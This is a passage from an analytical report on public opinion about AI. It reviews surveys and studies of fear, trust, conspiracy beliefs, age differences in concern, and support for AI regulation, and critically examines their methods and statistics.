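In Zhao and colleagues' model, two beliefs about AI lead to feelings of threat, lack of control and powerlessness, which in turn lead to conspiracy beliefs. The two beliefs concern how autonomous AI is, meaning how far it can act without human instructions, and how closely its interests match those of its users. The model estimates how much of the association between each of these beliefs and conspiracy beliefs runs through each feeling.

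People who saw AI as more autonomous held more conspiracy beliefs (coefficient 0.317). The paper prints the coefficient with a minus sign, which must be a mistake because the confidence interval runs from 0.202 to 0.433. People who thought AI's interests matched those of its users held fewer conspiracy beliefs (−0.267). Only perceived threat to society linked both views of AI to conspiracy beliefs, with indirect effects of 0.107 for autonomy and −0.111 for shared interests. Lack of control had a small, barely significant indirect effect for autonomy alone (0.031, *p* = 0.049). Powerlessness had no significant indirect effect for either view.

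Powerlessness has a correlation of 0.53 with conspiracy beliefs, but it can drop out of the model because people who felt powerless also tended to see AI as a threat to society. Among people who see AI as equally threatening to society, the correlation falls to about 0.20, by the partial correlation formula used above for climate anxiety. The correlation for lack of control falls from 0.54 to about 0.30.

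That powerlessness comes before suspicion is an assumption of the model. Participants answered all the questions in one session, so the results would look much the same if suspicion came first. A person who believes that governments and companies secretly use AI to control people has good reason to feel powerless. Some of the statements are also not obviously conspiracy theories. One was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly and infringe their privacy, which many critics of surveillance would consider accurate.

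The other three studies were experiments in which about 1,600 people in total, a quarter of them in China, read about an imaginary shopping assistant or a bank's chatbot. Describing the software as more autonomous raised conspiracy beliefs by 0.5 to 0.9 points on the seven-point scale, and describing it as serving users instead of the company lowered them by 0.5 to 0.8. The descriptions caused these changes, but Zhao and colleagues measured powerlessness only in the survey, so the experiments can't show that feeling powerless makes people suspicious.

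### Knowing how AI can help, fear and trust

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, surveyed 1,040 people in Britain and 2,195 in Japan online in November 2024. Respondents used scales from 1 to 7 to rate their agreement with "I know how AI technology can help me" (a measure of self-efficacy) and "AI scares me" (a measure of perceived threat), and to say how much they trusted AI.

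The researchers then predicted trust in AI in steps. They began with age, sex, education, politics, finances, willingness to take risks, and trust in government, scientists and other people. Next they added self-efficacy, then fear, then optimism about AI.

| | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-efficacy | 3.79 | 3.53 |
| Average fear | 4.48 | 4.88 |
| Average trust in AI | 3.41 | 2.48 |
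| Self-efficacy coefficient, before adding fear | 0.140 | 0.232 |
| Self-efficacy coefficient, after adding fear | 0.131 | 0.154 |
| Self-efficacy coefficient, after adding fear and optimism | 0.070 | 0.020 (not significant) |
| Fear coefficient, after adding optimism | −0.097 | −0.160 |

A coefficient of −0.160 means that, of two Britons who gave the same answers to everything else, the one who scored a point higher on fear would trust AI 0.16 points less. Between the two ends of the fear scale, the difference is almost a full point (6 × 0.160), which is large when the average Briton's trust is 2.48. In Japan, the difference is about 0.6 points.

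In Britain, self-efficacy no longer predicted trust in AI once Pickering and colleagues controlled for optimism. They think that knowing how AI can help makes people optimistic, and that optimism makes them trust it. But the optimism scale includes questions about AI's benefits, and someone who knows how AI can help her will almost certainly agree that it has some. The two measures may overlap too much to separate their effects.

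Neither measure is a good guide to powerlessness. A worker could know exactly how drafting software would help her and still have no say in whether her firm replaces her with it. The statement "AI scares me" measures an emotion, although it is used to test a hypothesis about the threat people think AI poses to society.

The study also doesn't test the main prediction of the extended parallel process model, that fear affects people differently depending on whether they feel able to act. Pickering and colleagues entered fear and self-efficacy as separate terms in their statistical model, which assumes that fear lowers trust by the same amount however capable a person feels. Their data are public, so another researcher could test the prediction by adding a term that multiplies fear by self-efficacy, but the outcome would still be trust in AI rather than political action.

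The researchers also asked workers how far they agreed that "AI will replace my job role entirely". In Japan, those who agreed trusted AI slightly more, and in Britain there was no significant association between agreement and trust, even though losing a job to a machine seems like an extreme case of losing control. Pickering and colleagues suggest that people in an ageing country with too few workers may see automation as necessary.

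Neither study measured whether people thought their government was doing enough about AI. The closest result is that people who trusted their government more also trusted AI more, in both countries and in every version of the model. That fits the idea that trust in institutions spreads to the technology they oversee, but it doesn't show whether people who feel powerless are more likely to think the government is doing too little.

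### What people say in their own words

Interviews show what people mean by control, which a poll's answer options hide. YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold 1,184 conversations with Americans between 15 and 30 April 2026. It asked people what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then based its follow-up questions on their answers, with a limit of 12 questions. Software also sorted the conversations into 13 themes.

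Powerlessness wasn't one of the themes, but participants talked about all three kinds of control. A man aged 35 to 44 said, "I'd like more control over how my data is used." He also wanted to choose when AI should suggest something and when it should act. A woman over 55 objected to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, deciding how her government should act, and thought society should decide instead. Fears about AI escaping human control came under long-term existential risk, which 20% of participants raised, compared with 63% who discussed everyday uses and 19% who discussed regulation and power.

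These percentages are not estimates of public opinion. The participants volunteered to talk to an AI interviewer, so people who avoid AI are probably missing. The opening question steered everyone towards companies, which may be one reason few people mentioned the government. People who didn't mention existential risk may still worry about it. The 20% who did mention it returned to it almost six times on average, but that may be because the AI interviewer kept asking about it.

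Focus groups have similar limits. The pollster who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's post held some with young Americans for the New York Times. Participants worried that AI was moving power towards companies and employers and away from workers like them. This is a complaint about bargaining power at work, which the polls on control don't cover. The post doesn't give the number of participants or quote them, and people in a group influence each other's answers. In an August 2025 survey that the post also cites, 57% of workers saw new technology more as an opportunity than a threat, so the focus groups may not be typical of workers.

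The Associated Press interviewed people who had taken part in the AP-NORC poll. The poll's sample was random, but reporters chose whom to quote. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines kill people, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He raised the two topics within a few sentences of each other, so it isn't clear whether he felt unable to control the fate of his job or of humanity. Answers to a poll question that mentions only "control" would be ambiguous in the same way.

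Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, also thought that AI would keep progressing on its own. She worried that people would overuse it and become lazy, but said its speed "doesn't really bother me". If a pollster asked only whether AI's progress was beyond their control, she and Theusch might well give the same answer.

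## How the feelings differ by age

In 2021, adults under 30 were the age group least worried about AI in the United States. By June 2026, they were more worried than people aged 50 to 64. The national average hardly moved after 2023 because rising worry among young adults offset falling worry among people aged 50 to 64.

McClain and Park break down by age the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI:

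| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the full latest survey. If about 500 respondents were under 30, the margin for that group was about 5 points, or about 7 points for a change between two surveys. The 16-point rise among under-30s since 2024 is well outside that margin, and so is the 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64 since 2023. The oldest group's 3-point rise since 2025 could easily be noise.

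Among people under 30, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11% after 2024. That drop equals about half of the group's rise in concern, and a drop in the share who felt both equally matches the other half. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were mainly excited barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so the group's fall in concern was almost entirely a shift to feeling both equally.

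### Age, cohort and period effects

Researchers look for three kinds of explanation when age groups differ. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. If people become warier of new technology as they get older, today's 25-year-olds will be as wary at 70 as today's 70-year-olds are. A cohort effect comes from the generation a person was born into, so people who had chatbots at school might see AI differently all their lives. A period effect comes from events that reach everyone at about the same time, such as the launch of ChatGPT.

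Statistics alone cannot fully separate the three, because a person's age is always the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Suppose a model predicts concern as

concern = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year.

Adding any number *k* to *a* and *c*, and subtracting it from *p*, changes the prediction by *k* × (age − survey year + birth year), which is always zero. For example, a model in which concern rises by 1 point with each year of age fits exactly as well as one in which age has no effect, concern rises by 1 point each calendar year, and each later birth year lowers it by 1 point. This problem affects only steady trends, so sudden jumps and reversals, several of which appear in Pew's table, can still rule out some explanations.

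Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in all four age groups between 2022 and 2023, which looks like a period effect, a change that affects all ages equally. Over the next three years, it rose by 13 points among the youngest and 3 points among people aged 30 to 49, but fell by 12 points and 2 points in the two older groups. A period effect alone could not have caused these later differences.

In the early surveys, concern rose steadily from the youngest group to the oldest, which an age effect alone could explain. An age effect alone doesn't explain the 2026 results, in which people aged 50 to 64 were the least concerned. Those aged 65 and over were the most concerned in all six surveys, but this could be because of their age or when they were born.

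A cohort effect would work by replacement, as younger people enter an age group and older ones leave it. Only about two of the 12 birth years among adults under 30 changed between 2024 and 2026. If the people who stayed had kept their views, and 39% of them were mainly concerned, the group could have reached only

(10/12) × 39% + (2/12) × 100% ≈ 49%

even if every single newcomer had been mainly concerned. The actual figure was 55%, so many people in their twenties must have changed their minds. The same goes for the 50–64 group. Since 2023 about a fifth of its members have aged out, and people from the next group down, 48% of whom were mainly concerned, have taken their place. That would lower the group's figure by about 2 points, and it fell by 12.

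The table is consistent with a change in 2023 that affected all age groups, followed by events or experiences that affected them differently. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check this directly by comparing the answers of people who responded in both 2024 and 2026.

### Young people's anger, hope and distrust

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports what 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 said about AI between 24 February and 4 March. Gallup ran the survey with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. Gallup drew the adults from its randomly recruited panel and reached the 695 youngest through parents on the panel. The table shows how many agreed that AI made them feel each emotion. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

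| "Artificial intelligence makes me..." | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | Not asked | 49% |
| Anxious | About the same as 2026 | 42% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% |

The margin of error is 3.6 points for one survey and about 5 for a change between two surveys of this size, so the rise in anger is unlikely to be due to chance. The National AI Opinion Monitor found a similar rise among adults of all ages, but it surveyed volunteers. Gallup recruited its respondents at random, which makes it more likely that the rise is real, at least among the young.

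Young people's anger rose while their anxiety stayed the same, so they, like adults in general, may have become quicker to blame someone, though Gallup did not ask whom they might blame.

Young people who never use AI were angrier than those who use it every day (59% against 18%). Nonusers make up 19% of the age group but more than a third of its angry members. Daily users were also less anxious (28% against 60%) and more hopeful (38% against 2%), but their excitement fell 18 points in a year and their hope fell 11. In The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), Gallup's Zach Hrynowski describes the heaviest users as angrier than before, but in Gallup's report their anger is statistically similar to the previous year's. Most of the increase in anger therefore probably came from people who use AI less often.

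Young people's ability to use AI is a poor guide to how they feel about it. Among school pupils, 56% expected to know how to use AI in daily life after leaving school, up 12 points in a year. The share whose school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%. These pupils are only part of the sample, and they may be calmer than the young adults. But the figures give little reason to expect training and visible rules to restore enthusiasm on their own.

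Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* defines Gen Z as people born between 1997 and 2012. If Gallup interviewed people with the same birth years in 2025, a difference between generations cannot explain the change, because both surveys covered the same generation a year apart.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from its separate survey with Bentley University, shows young adults becoming more negative on three measures at once:

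| Adults aged 18–29 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% |
| Do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly | 29% | 41% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 62% | 75% |
| AI will increase the number of US jobs over ten years | 14% | 5% |

In 2024, only 27% of this group thought AI did more harm than good. The 12-point rise in complete distrust of businesses is one clue to whom the angry young people blame, although Gallup questioned different people in the two surveys.

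British university students are more hopeful about AI than the general public, but also more worried that it will cause civil unrest. King's College London surveyed 1,000 students as well as the general public. Among students, 47% thought AI was positive for the UK, compared with 28% of the public, and 56% were excited about new job opportunities, twice the public's share. But 34% of students expected AI to eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public. This difference is much larger than chance would produce in samples of this size.

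The students may expect both large benefits and large disruption from AI because they believe it is powerful, but King's College London did not test this explanation. Six in ten expected AI to have made the job market much tougher by the time they graduated, and 30% would choose a different degree because of it. Students are not typical of everyone their age. King's College London also surveyed 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, but its published summary mostly compares the students with the public.

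### Whether the question explains why polls disagree

Two American polls from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the YouGov survey a week earlier, CBS News found that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Results from other polls show how much the size and direction of the age gap depend on the question:

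| Poll (2026) | What the respondent said | Ages 18–29 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew), June | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 55% | 59% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February | AI will have a negative effect on society over 20 years | 48% | 35% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February | AI will have a negative effect on them personally over 20 years | 37% | 28% |
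| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will have a negative effect on the US over ten years | 47% | 30% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will have a negative effect on jobs over ten years | 69% | 50% |

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report the February figures in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. In polls, the oldest adults are about as concerned about AI as the youngest, but young adults make gloomier forecasts. *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (Texas Scorecard, 2026) reports that concern about AI also appeared consistent across adult age groups in Quinnipiac's March survey.

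Older people are more often unsure, which explains part of the age gap in forecasts. In Pew's February survey, 21% of people aged 65 and over were not sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of adults under 30. Among those who gave an opinion, 52% of the youngest and 44% of the oldest expected a negative effect, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. Leaving out people who were unsure makes no difference to Annenberg's result, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

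The wording of the question doesn't explain AP-NORC's result, however. The Los Angeles Times mentions the age gap while discussing whether AI is developing "too fast". Gottfried and colleagues asked nearly the same question in February and found almost no difference by age, as 61% to 65% of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly. Young people may have become more worried about the pace in the seven months between the polls, or one of the results may be partly chance. Labow reports that the AP-NORC poll had an overall margin of error of 2.9 points. If a fifth of the sample was under 30 and a similar share was over 60, a gap between those two groups would have to reach about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. The Los Angeles Times gives no percentages by age.

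The size of the age gap also depends on which brackets a pollster compares. In Pew's June results, adults under 30 were 4 points less concerned than people aged 65 and over but 8 points more concerned than people aged 50 to 64. A pollster who compares adults under 30 with everyone aged 50 and over could find no gap. CBS News' remark summarizes answers to many questions, so it may be compatible with a moderate gap on one of them.

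### Fear about jobs and fear of catastrophe

By 2026, adults under 30 were as likely as those aged 30 to 64 to tell Pew that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years. The share of under-30s who expected this had risen from 61% in 2024 to 73%. Adults 65 and older were less pessimistic, at 63%.

Polls differ on which age group is the most pessimistic. In March, the headline of the Quinnipiac University Poll described Gen Z as the most pessimistic. In May, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. In the Bentley survey, 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expected job losses, compared with 75% of those under 30. These polls used different age brackets and questions, and young people's opinions were changing quickly, so none of the rankings deserves much weight.

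Fear for one's own job follows a different pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring how worried people were that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours. Many older respondents were not working, so the fairest comparison leaves out everyone who gave that answer:

| Age | Worried, all adults | Not working | Worried, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 13% | 33% |
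| 30–49 | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 30% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 73% | 30% |

Young adults were more pessimistic than people in their thirties and forties about jobs in general, but less worried about their own. They may be thinking of jobs they don't have yet, which a question about losing a job doesn't cover. People in their thirties and forties are also more likely to have a mortgage or children, so they have more to lose. If that explains the difference, it would be an age effect, and today's young adults would come to share the worry as they get older.

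The evidence on catastrophe is much weaker. No pollster seems to have published a 2026 breakdown by age of the fear that AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' September survey asked whether AI models would act on their own to harm people, but CBS commented on age only for the survey as a whole. British students expect civil unrest, which is a kind of catastrophe, but they were asked about unrest caused by job losses. Young people's growing concern is therefore not evidence of a growing fear of extinction. Their answers have demonstrably changed only on questions about work, usefulness, and trust in businesses.

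### Age and the belief that the government does too little

If fear and pessimism produced the belief in government inaction, young people should hold it far more often than old people. They don't. Annenberg's two surveys give the share of each age group who said that the government had done too little to regulate AI:

| Age | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 70% | 74% |
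| 30–49 | 57% | 64% |
| 50–64 | 65% | 67% |
| 65 and over | 73% | 70% |

The youngest group had only 213 people in the summer survey, so its margin of error was about 8 points after weighting. The difference between the youngest and oldest groups is therefore noise in both surveys. The lower figure for people aged 30 to 49 is more likely to be real, because it appeared in both surveys and was 16 points lower than the oldest group's in the spring.

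Only 30% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, but 70% said the government had done too little. At least 40% of the group must therefore want more regulation without expecting AI to do more harm than good. They might see rules as an ordinary precaution, or they might be unsure what AI will do and want someone to monitor it. People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their own jobs but the least likely to say the government had done too little. Ruth, who is 45, is in this group, and its answers offer little support for the idea that fear for her job would make her blame the government.

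Pew's June report on age includes only a general statement about trust and doesn't give an age breakdown of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. CBS News found in May that majorities in every age group doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately. Annenberg's spring survey also shows little sign of an age gap over who should lead on regulating AI. Between 48% and 56% of each age group wanted the federal government to lead, and 13% to 17% wanted the states to.

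Age breakdowns of support for particular rules are scarce. The closest in Annenberg's surveys is for opposition to new data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, though this concerns construction and not the technology's safety. Between spring and summer, opposition to a data centre in their own area rose from 58% to 70% among people under 30 and from 41% to 57% among those aged 65 and over. It rose by 8 and 13 points in the two groups in between. This is much closer to a pure period effect than the recent changes in Pew's table, since opposition rose in every age group within four months.

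Young people sometimes distinguish between what an institution could do and what it does. In the King's College London survey, 60% of students thought universities could prepare them for AI, but only 36% said they were being prepared. No youth survey on AI seems to have included the same two questions about governments. Such a survey would show whether young people doubt their government's ability or its willingness to act, and a comparable sample of older people would show whether that doubt changes with age.

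### Young people in other countries

The American pattern is not universal. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) compares adults under 35 with those aged 50 and over in 37 countries. Based on medians across countries, younger adults were more likely to be mainly excited and more likely to be equally concerned and excited, while older adults were more likely to be mainly concerned. In almost every country, younger adults had also heard or read more about AI. In Spain, 67% had heard or read a lot, compared with 16% of those aged 50 and over.

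However, other countries may be following the United States. In Sweden, the share of adults under 35 who were mainly concerned rose from 24% to 45% in one year, while the share among people over 50 rose from 36% to 43%. Concern among young people also rose in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. The American rise is therefore unlikely to be mainly a reaction to American politics.

In some countries, young people are also more likely than older people to expect job losses. In the Philippines, 36% of adults under 35 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, compared with 11% of people over 50. Older people there and elsewhere were more often unsure, as in the American surveys, but they were not more hopeful about jobs.

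GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* compares members of Gen Z in 33 countries and territories. The opinion research company asked 31,960 people of all ages, online in July and August 2025, how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were. These are the shares of Gen Z who answered "very serious" in some of them:

| Country | "Very serious" |
|---|---|
| India | 40% |
| United States | 40% |
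| Indonesia | 39% |
| South Africa | 39% |
| Kenya | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 30% |
| Germany | 24% |
| Sweden | 18% |
| China | 13% |
| Italy | 13% |
| Japan | 12% |

The question doesn't specify which dangers. GlobeScan's samples average fewer than 1,000 people of all ages per country, so the Gen Z groups are small and small differences in rank mean little, but the large differences still need explaining. Italian adults were among the most concerned in Pew's 2025 survey, so Italy's low figure here suggests either that young Italians are less concerned than older Italians or that people can be concerned about AI without considering it one of the world's very serious problems. Young Indians and Indonesians are near the top of the ranking even though adults in both countries tend to be enthusiastic about AI. The survey was also conducted online, so it misses poor and rural young people in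 countries such as India and Kenya.

Hope is much more common in a 2026 survey of people aged 18 to 35 in Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with Britain included for comparison. The charity Restless Development ran the survey with academics at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge, who describe the results in Stuff (2026). Of the 1,864 respondents, nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education and learning, and half expected it to improve their work and economic opportunities within five years. But 32% to 50%, depending on the country, were concerned about AI's effect on their future income.

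The respondents were probably better connected than most people their age. Two-thirds used AI every day, although more than half of those in every African country except Nigeria said the cost of data limited their access. The survey averaged fewer than 200 respondents per country, so it is more useful for its broad pattern than for national figures.

In this survey, the people who used AI most often were the most worried about it, especially about who owned their data and how much power AI companies had. Gallup found the opposite among young Americans, whose daily users were the least anxious. The results may differ because this survey measured particular concerns and Gallup measured feelings. A daily user could enjoy a chatbot and still object to what its maker does with her data. Respondents to this survey overwhelmingly thought that governments, not technology companies, should set the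 rules on AI and privacy, so hope about AI did not lead them to oppose regulation.

### Why young Americans may have changed their minds

Nobody has shown why young Americans turned against AI. The table compares how each age group's answers to Pew changed between 2024 and 2026, in percentage points.

| Age | Mainly concerned about AI | Uses chatbots | Expects fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +16 | +11 | +12 |
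| 30–49 | +4 | +20 | +8 |
| 50–64 | −9 | +17 | +3 |
| 65 and over | 0 | +11 | +5 |

Experience with chatbots alone does not explain the changes. It might have calmed people aged 50 to 64, whose use rose from 25% to 42%. But use rose even more among people aged 30 to 49, and their concern went up slightly. The increases in use are approximate because Pew changed the question between the two surveys.

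Expectations about jobs fit the differences by age better. The four age groups rank in the same order by change in pessimism about jobs as by change in concern about AI. Four groups are too few to prove a link, and people who are turning against AI for other reasons may also become gloomier about jobs. Growing pessimism about jobs also can't explain why concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, who had become slightly more pessimistic.

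Hrynowski of Gallup offers the same explanation as a "working theory". He suspects that school-leavers and students fear AI will take the jobs they have been preparing for. Young people have some grounds for that fear. King's College London cites a job site's figures showing that advertised entry-level jobs in Britain fell by 32% between the launch of ChatGPT and June 2025, though the figures do not show how much of the fall was due to AI. Only 19% of British students named AI as the main cause of the decline, but that was nearly twice the public's share.

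Disappointment with the tools is another possible explanation, and Gallup has some direct evidence for it. The share of young people who agreed that AI helped them work faster fell from 66% to 56% in a year, and the share who thought it would help them come up with new ideas fell from 42% to 31%. Eight in ten thought AI tools designed for speed were likely to make learning harder in the future. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30 said chatbots hurt their own creativity, compared with 2% of people aged 65 and over, few of whom use chatbots. Disappointment would explain why daily users became less excited, but not why people who never use AI are angry.

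Hrynowski also suggests that young people distrust AI because they grew up with warnings about the harms of social media. This is a guess about a cohort effect, and it doesn't easily explain the timing. The same young people had already lived through most of those warnings by 2024, when they were the age group least concerned about AI. Growing up with the warnings might still have made them quicker to distrust AI once something else went wrong.

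The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, a newsletter about Gen Z, distinguishes the generation's older members, who finished school before chatbots existed, from its younger members, who used them there. School pupils in Gallup's survey were more likely than young adults to use AI every week (56% against 48%), and less likely to think that it would make learning harder (74% against 83%). This difference might last, or the pupils might become more sceptical once they start looking for work.

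Finally, young people might be gloomier about everything. Gallup's *New Study Reveals a Growing Struggle for Meaning and Purpose* (2026) found that 51% of Gen Z adults felt their lives lacked meaning, purpose or both. Gallup did not connect that result with views of AI. If it asked the same people about both over several years, it could check whether those whose lives felt emptier turned against AI more than those who were content.

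## Support for governance measures and what predicts it

Young Americans make more pessimistic forecasts about AI than people over 65, but the two groups are about equally likely to say that the government has done too little, so pessimism can't be the only reason people want AI regulated. Several researchers have looked at other possible reasons, such as trust in government, distrust of companies and opinions of existing rules.

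### How much support each measure has

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% called it very important. "Guardrails" could mean anything from parental controls to a licence for every new model. Answers are more informative when pollsters describe a measure and mention something people might have to give up for it.

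Quinnipiac did this in the same poll. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to weigh caution against competition with China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a similar result from the 2025 Axios Harris poll. In Britain, King's College London asked about a tax to pay for retraining.

| Poll | What people supported | What they might give up | Support |
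|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards | Speed of AI development | 86% (9% opposed) |
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Developing AI carefully to manage its risks | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
| The Daily Beast (Axios Harris), 2025 | Getting AI right | Speed of progress | 77% |
| King's College London, April 2026 | A tax for retraining | Money, for whoever pays the tax | 53% |

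Broader questions drew less support than the American questions in the table. In Navigator Research's October poll, 66% wanted more regulation of AI. In the National AI Opinion Monitor, the Rutgers survey of volunteers, 59% favoured strict regulation. In Britain, 66% told King's College London that they wanted AI closely regulated. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing.

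The words "even if it slows down AI development" probably didn't lower support because most Americans don't see slower development as a drawback. In the September AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, the Los Angeles Times reports. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* gives almost the same result for registered voters, with six in ten saying too quickly and 6% too slowly. To people who think AI is developing too fast, a slowdown is a benefit. Competition with China isn't a high priority for most Americans either. Slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called it highly important for the government, compared with about eight in ten for human control of AI.

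A better test would mention a loss that people would mind. For example, a pollster could ask whether people would still want independent safety standards if those standards delayed new medicines. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, by far the highest share for any field. The British tax is the only measure in the table that costs money, and it had the least support, although its result also depends on who people expected to pay.

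Quinnipiac also asked how US companies should pace AI development, offering four options. 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. The 77% who favored slowing or stopping exceeds the 64% who answered "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll, perhaps because slowing down looks moderate next to stopping.

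In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI regulation, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third must have supported both. Most respondents also expected superhuman AI to be developed anyway, so many supported limits despite that expectation.

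The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, polled 1,228 Americans in January 2025, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. When people had to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation at all, 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation, which leaves about a third undecided. The 48% does not mean that half of Americans want a ban, because 73% chose mandatory safety measures with approval by a government board before release when the group offered that option. In June 2026, voters polled by the institute again chose mandatory standards over every alternative, according to its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute chose which alternatives to offer against its preferred policy, so these results are weaker evidence than Quinnipiac's 86%.

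In the January 2025 poll, 74% of both Democrats and Republicans supported the mandatory safety rules, while 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans supported a proposal for Congress to authorise the government's own AI Safety Institute. This comparison is useful whatever the group's motives. It is roughly what one would expect if people who doubt the government still want it to restrain companies but don't want to build up its agencies. However, many people in both parties were unsure about the institute, so some of the gap may reflect unfamiliarity with it, and the popular rules also relied on a government board.

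### How much of the demand comes from pessimism

Annenberg's spring survey shows how much the belief that the government has done too little depends on pessimism about AI. Annenberg asked respondents what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. The last column of the table gives each group's size multiplied by the share of that group who said "too little".

| Expected effect of AI | Share of adults | "Too little" regulation | Points contributed to the 65% total |
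|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 22% | 83% | 18 |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% | 18 |
| Very positive | 7% | 43% | 3 |
| Everyone else, including people who were unsure | 39% | About 65% (implied by the total) | 26 |

The most pessimistic people were nearly twice as likely as the most optimistic to say that the government had done too little. The 40-point gap between them is wider than the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. But people who expected equal good and harm accounted for as many of these responses as the most pessimistic group, because there were more of them.

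If all the pessimists, both "somewhat" and "very", had answered like the middle group, the share saying "too little" would have fallen by at most 42% × (83 − 57), or about 11 points, to 54%, which is still a majority. This assumes that the "somewhat" pessimistic were no more dissatisfied than the "very" pessimistic. If everyone had answered like the most optimistic group, the share would have been 43%.

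That last number is uncertain because only about 93 respondents were very optimistic. The margin of error for this group is about 13 points after weighting, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 56%. Still, hardly any of them thought there was too much regulation, and 53% said the amount was about right. This fits Navigator Research's result for frequent users, who were more hopeful than anxious about AI, and most of whom wanted more regulation.

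The belief that the government is doing too little may also cause pessimism, rather than the other way around. If Ruth, the invented legal secretary, thinks Congress will never act to control AI, she has a reason to expect the worst from it over the next ten years.

### Perceived risk and trust in the United States

Breakdowns like Annenberg's can show only one factor at a time. To separate several factors, researchers use regression, which estimates how much the outcome differs between people who differ on one factor but are alike on the others.

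Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, did this with 1,099 American adults from online panels, questioned between May and July 2023 and chosen to match the census. They measured two outcomes on scales from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"):

- Support for slowing AI down, the average of three statements on public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development.
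- Support for bans, the average of three statements on banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and the development of sentient AI.

Average support was 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for bans, somewhat above the midpoint of 4. Bullock and colleagues used four predictors: trust in government, trust in AI companies, trust in AI technologies such as chatbots, and perceived risk. They measured perceived risk with four statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction". They also took account of age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI.

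The analysis used seemingly unrelated regression, which estimates two equations together and allows for people favouring both slowing AI down and bans for reasons the survey didn't measure. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out the answers are) by which support rises when a predictor rises by one SD.

| Predictor | Slowing down, without risk in the model | Bans, without risk | Slowing down, with risk | Bans, with risk |
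|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
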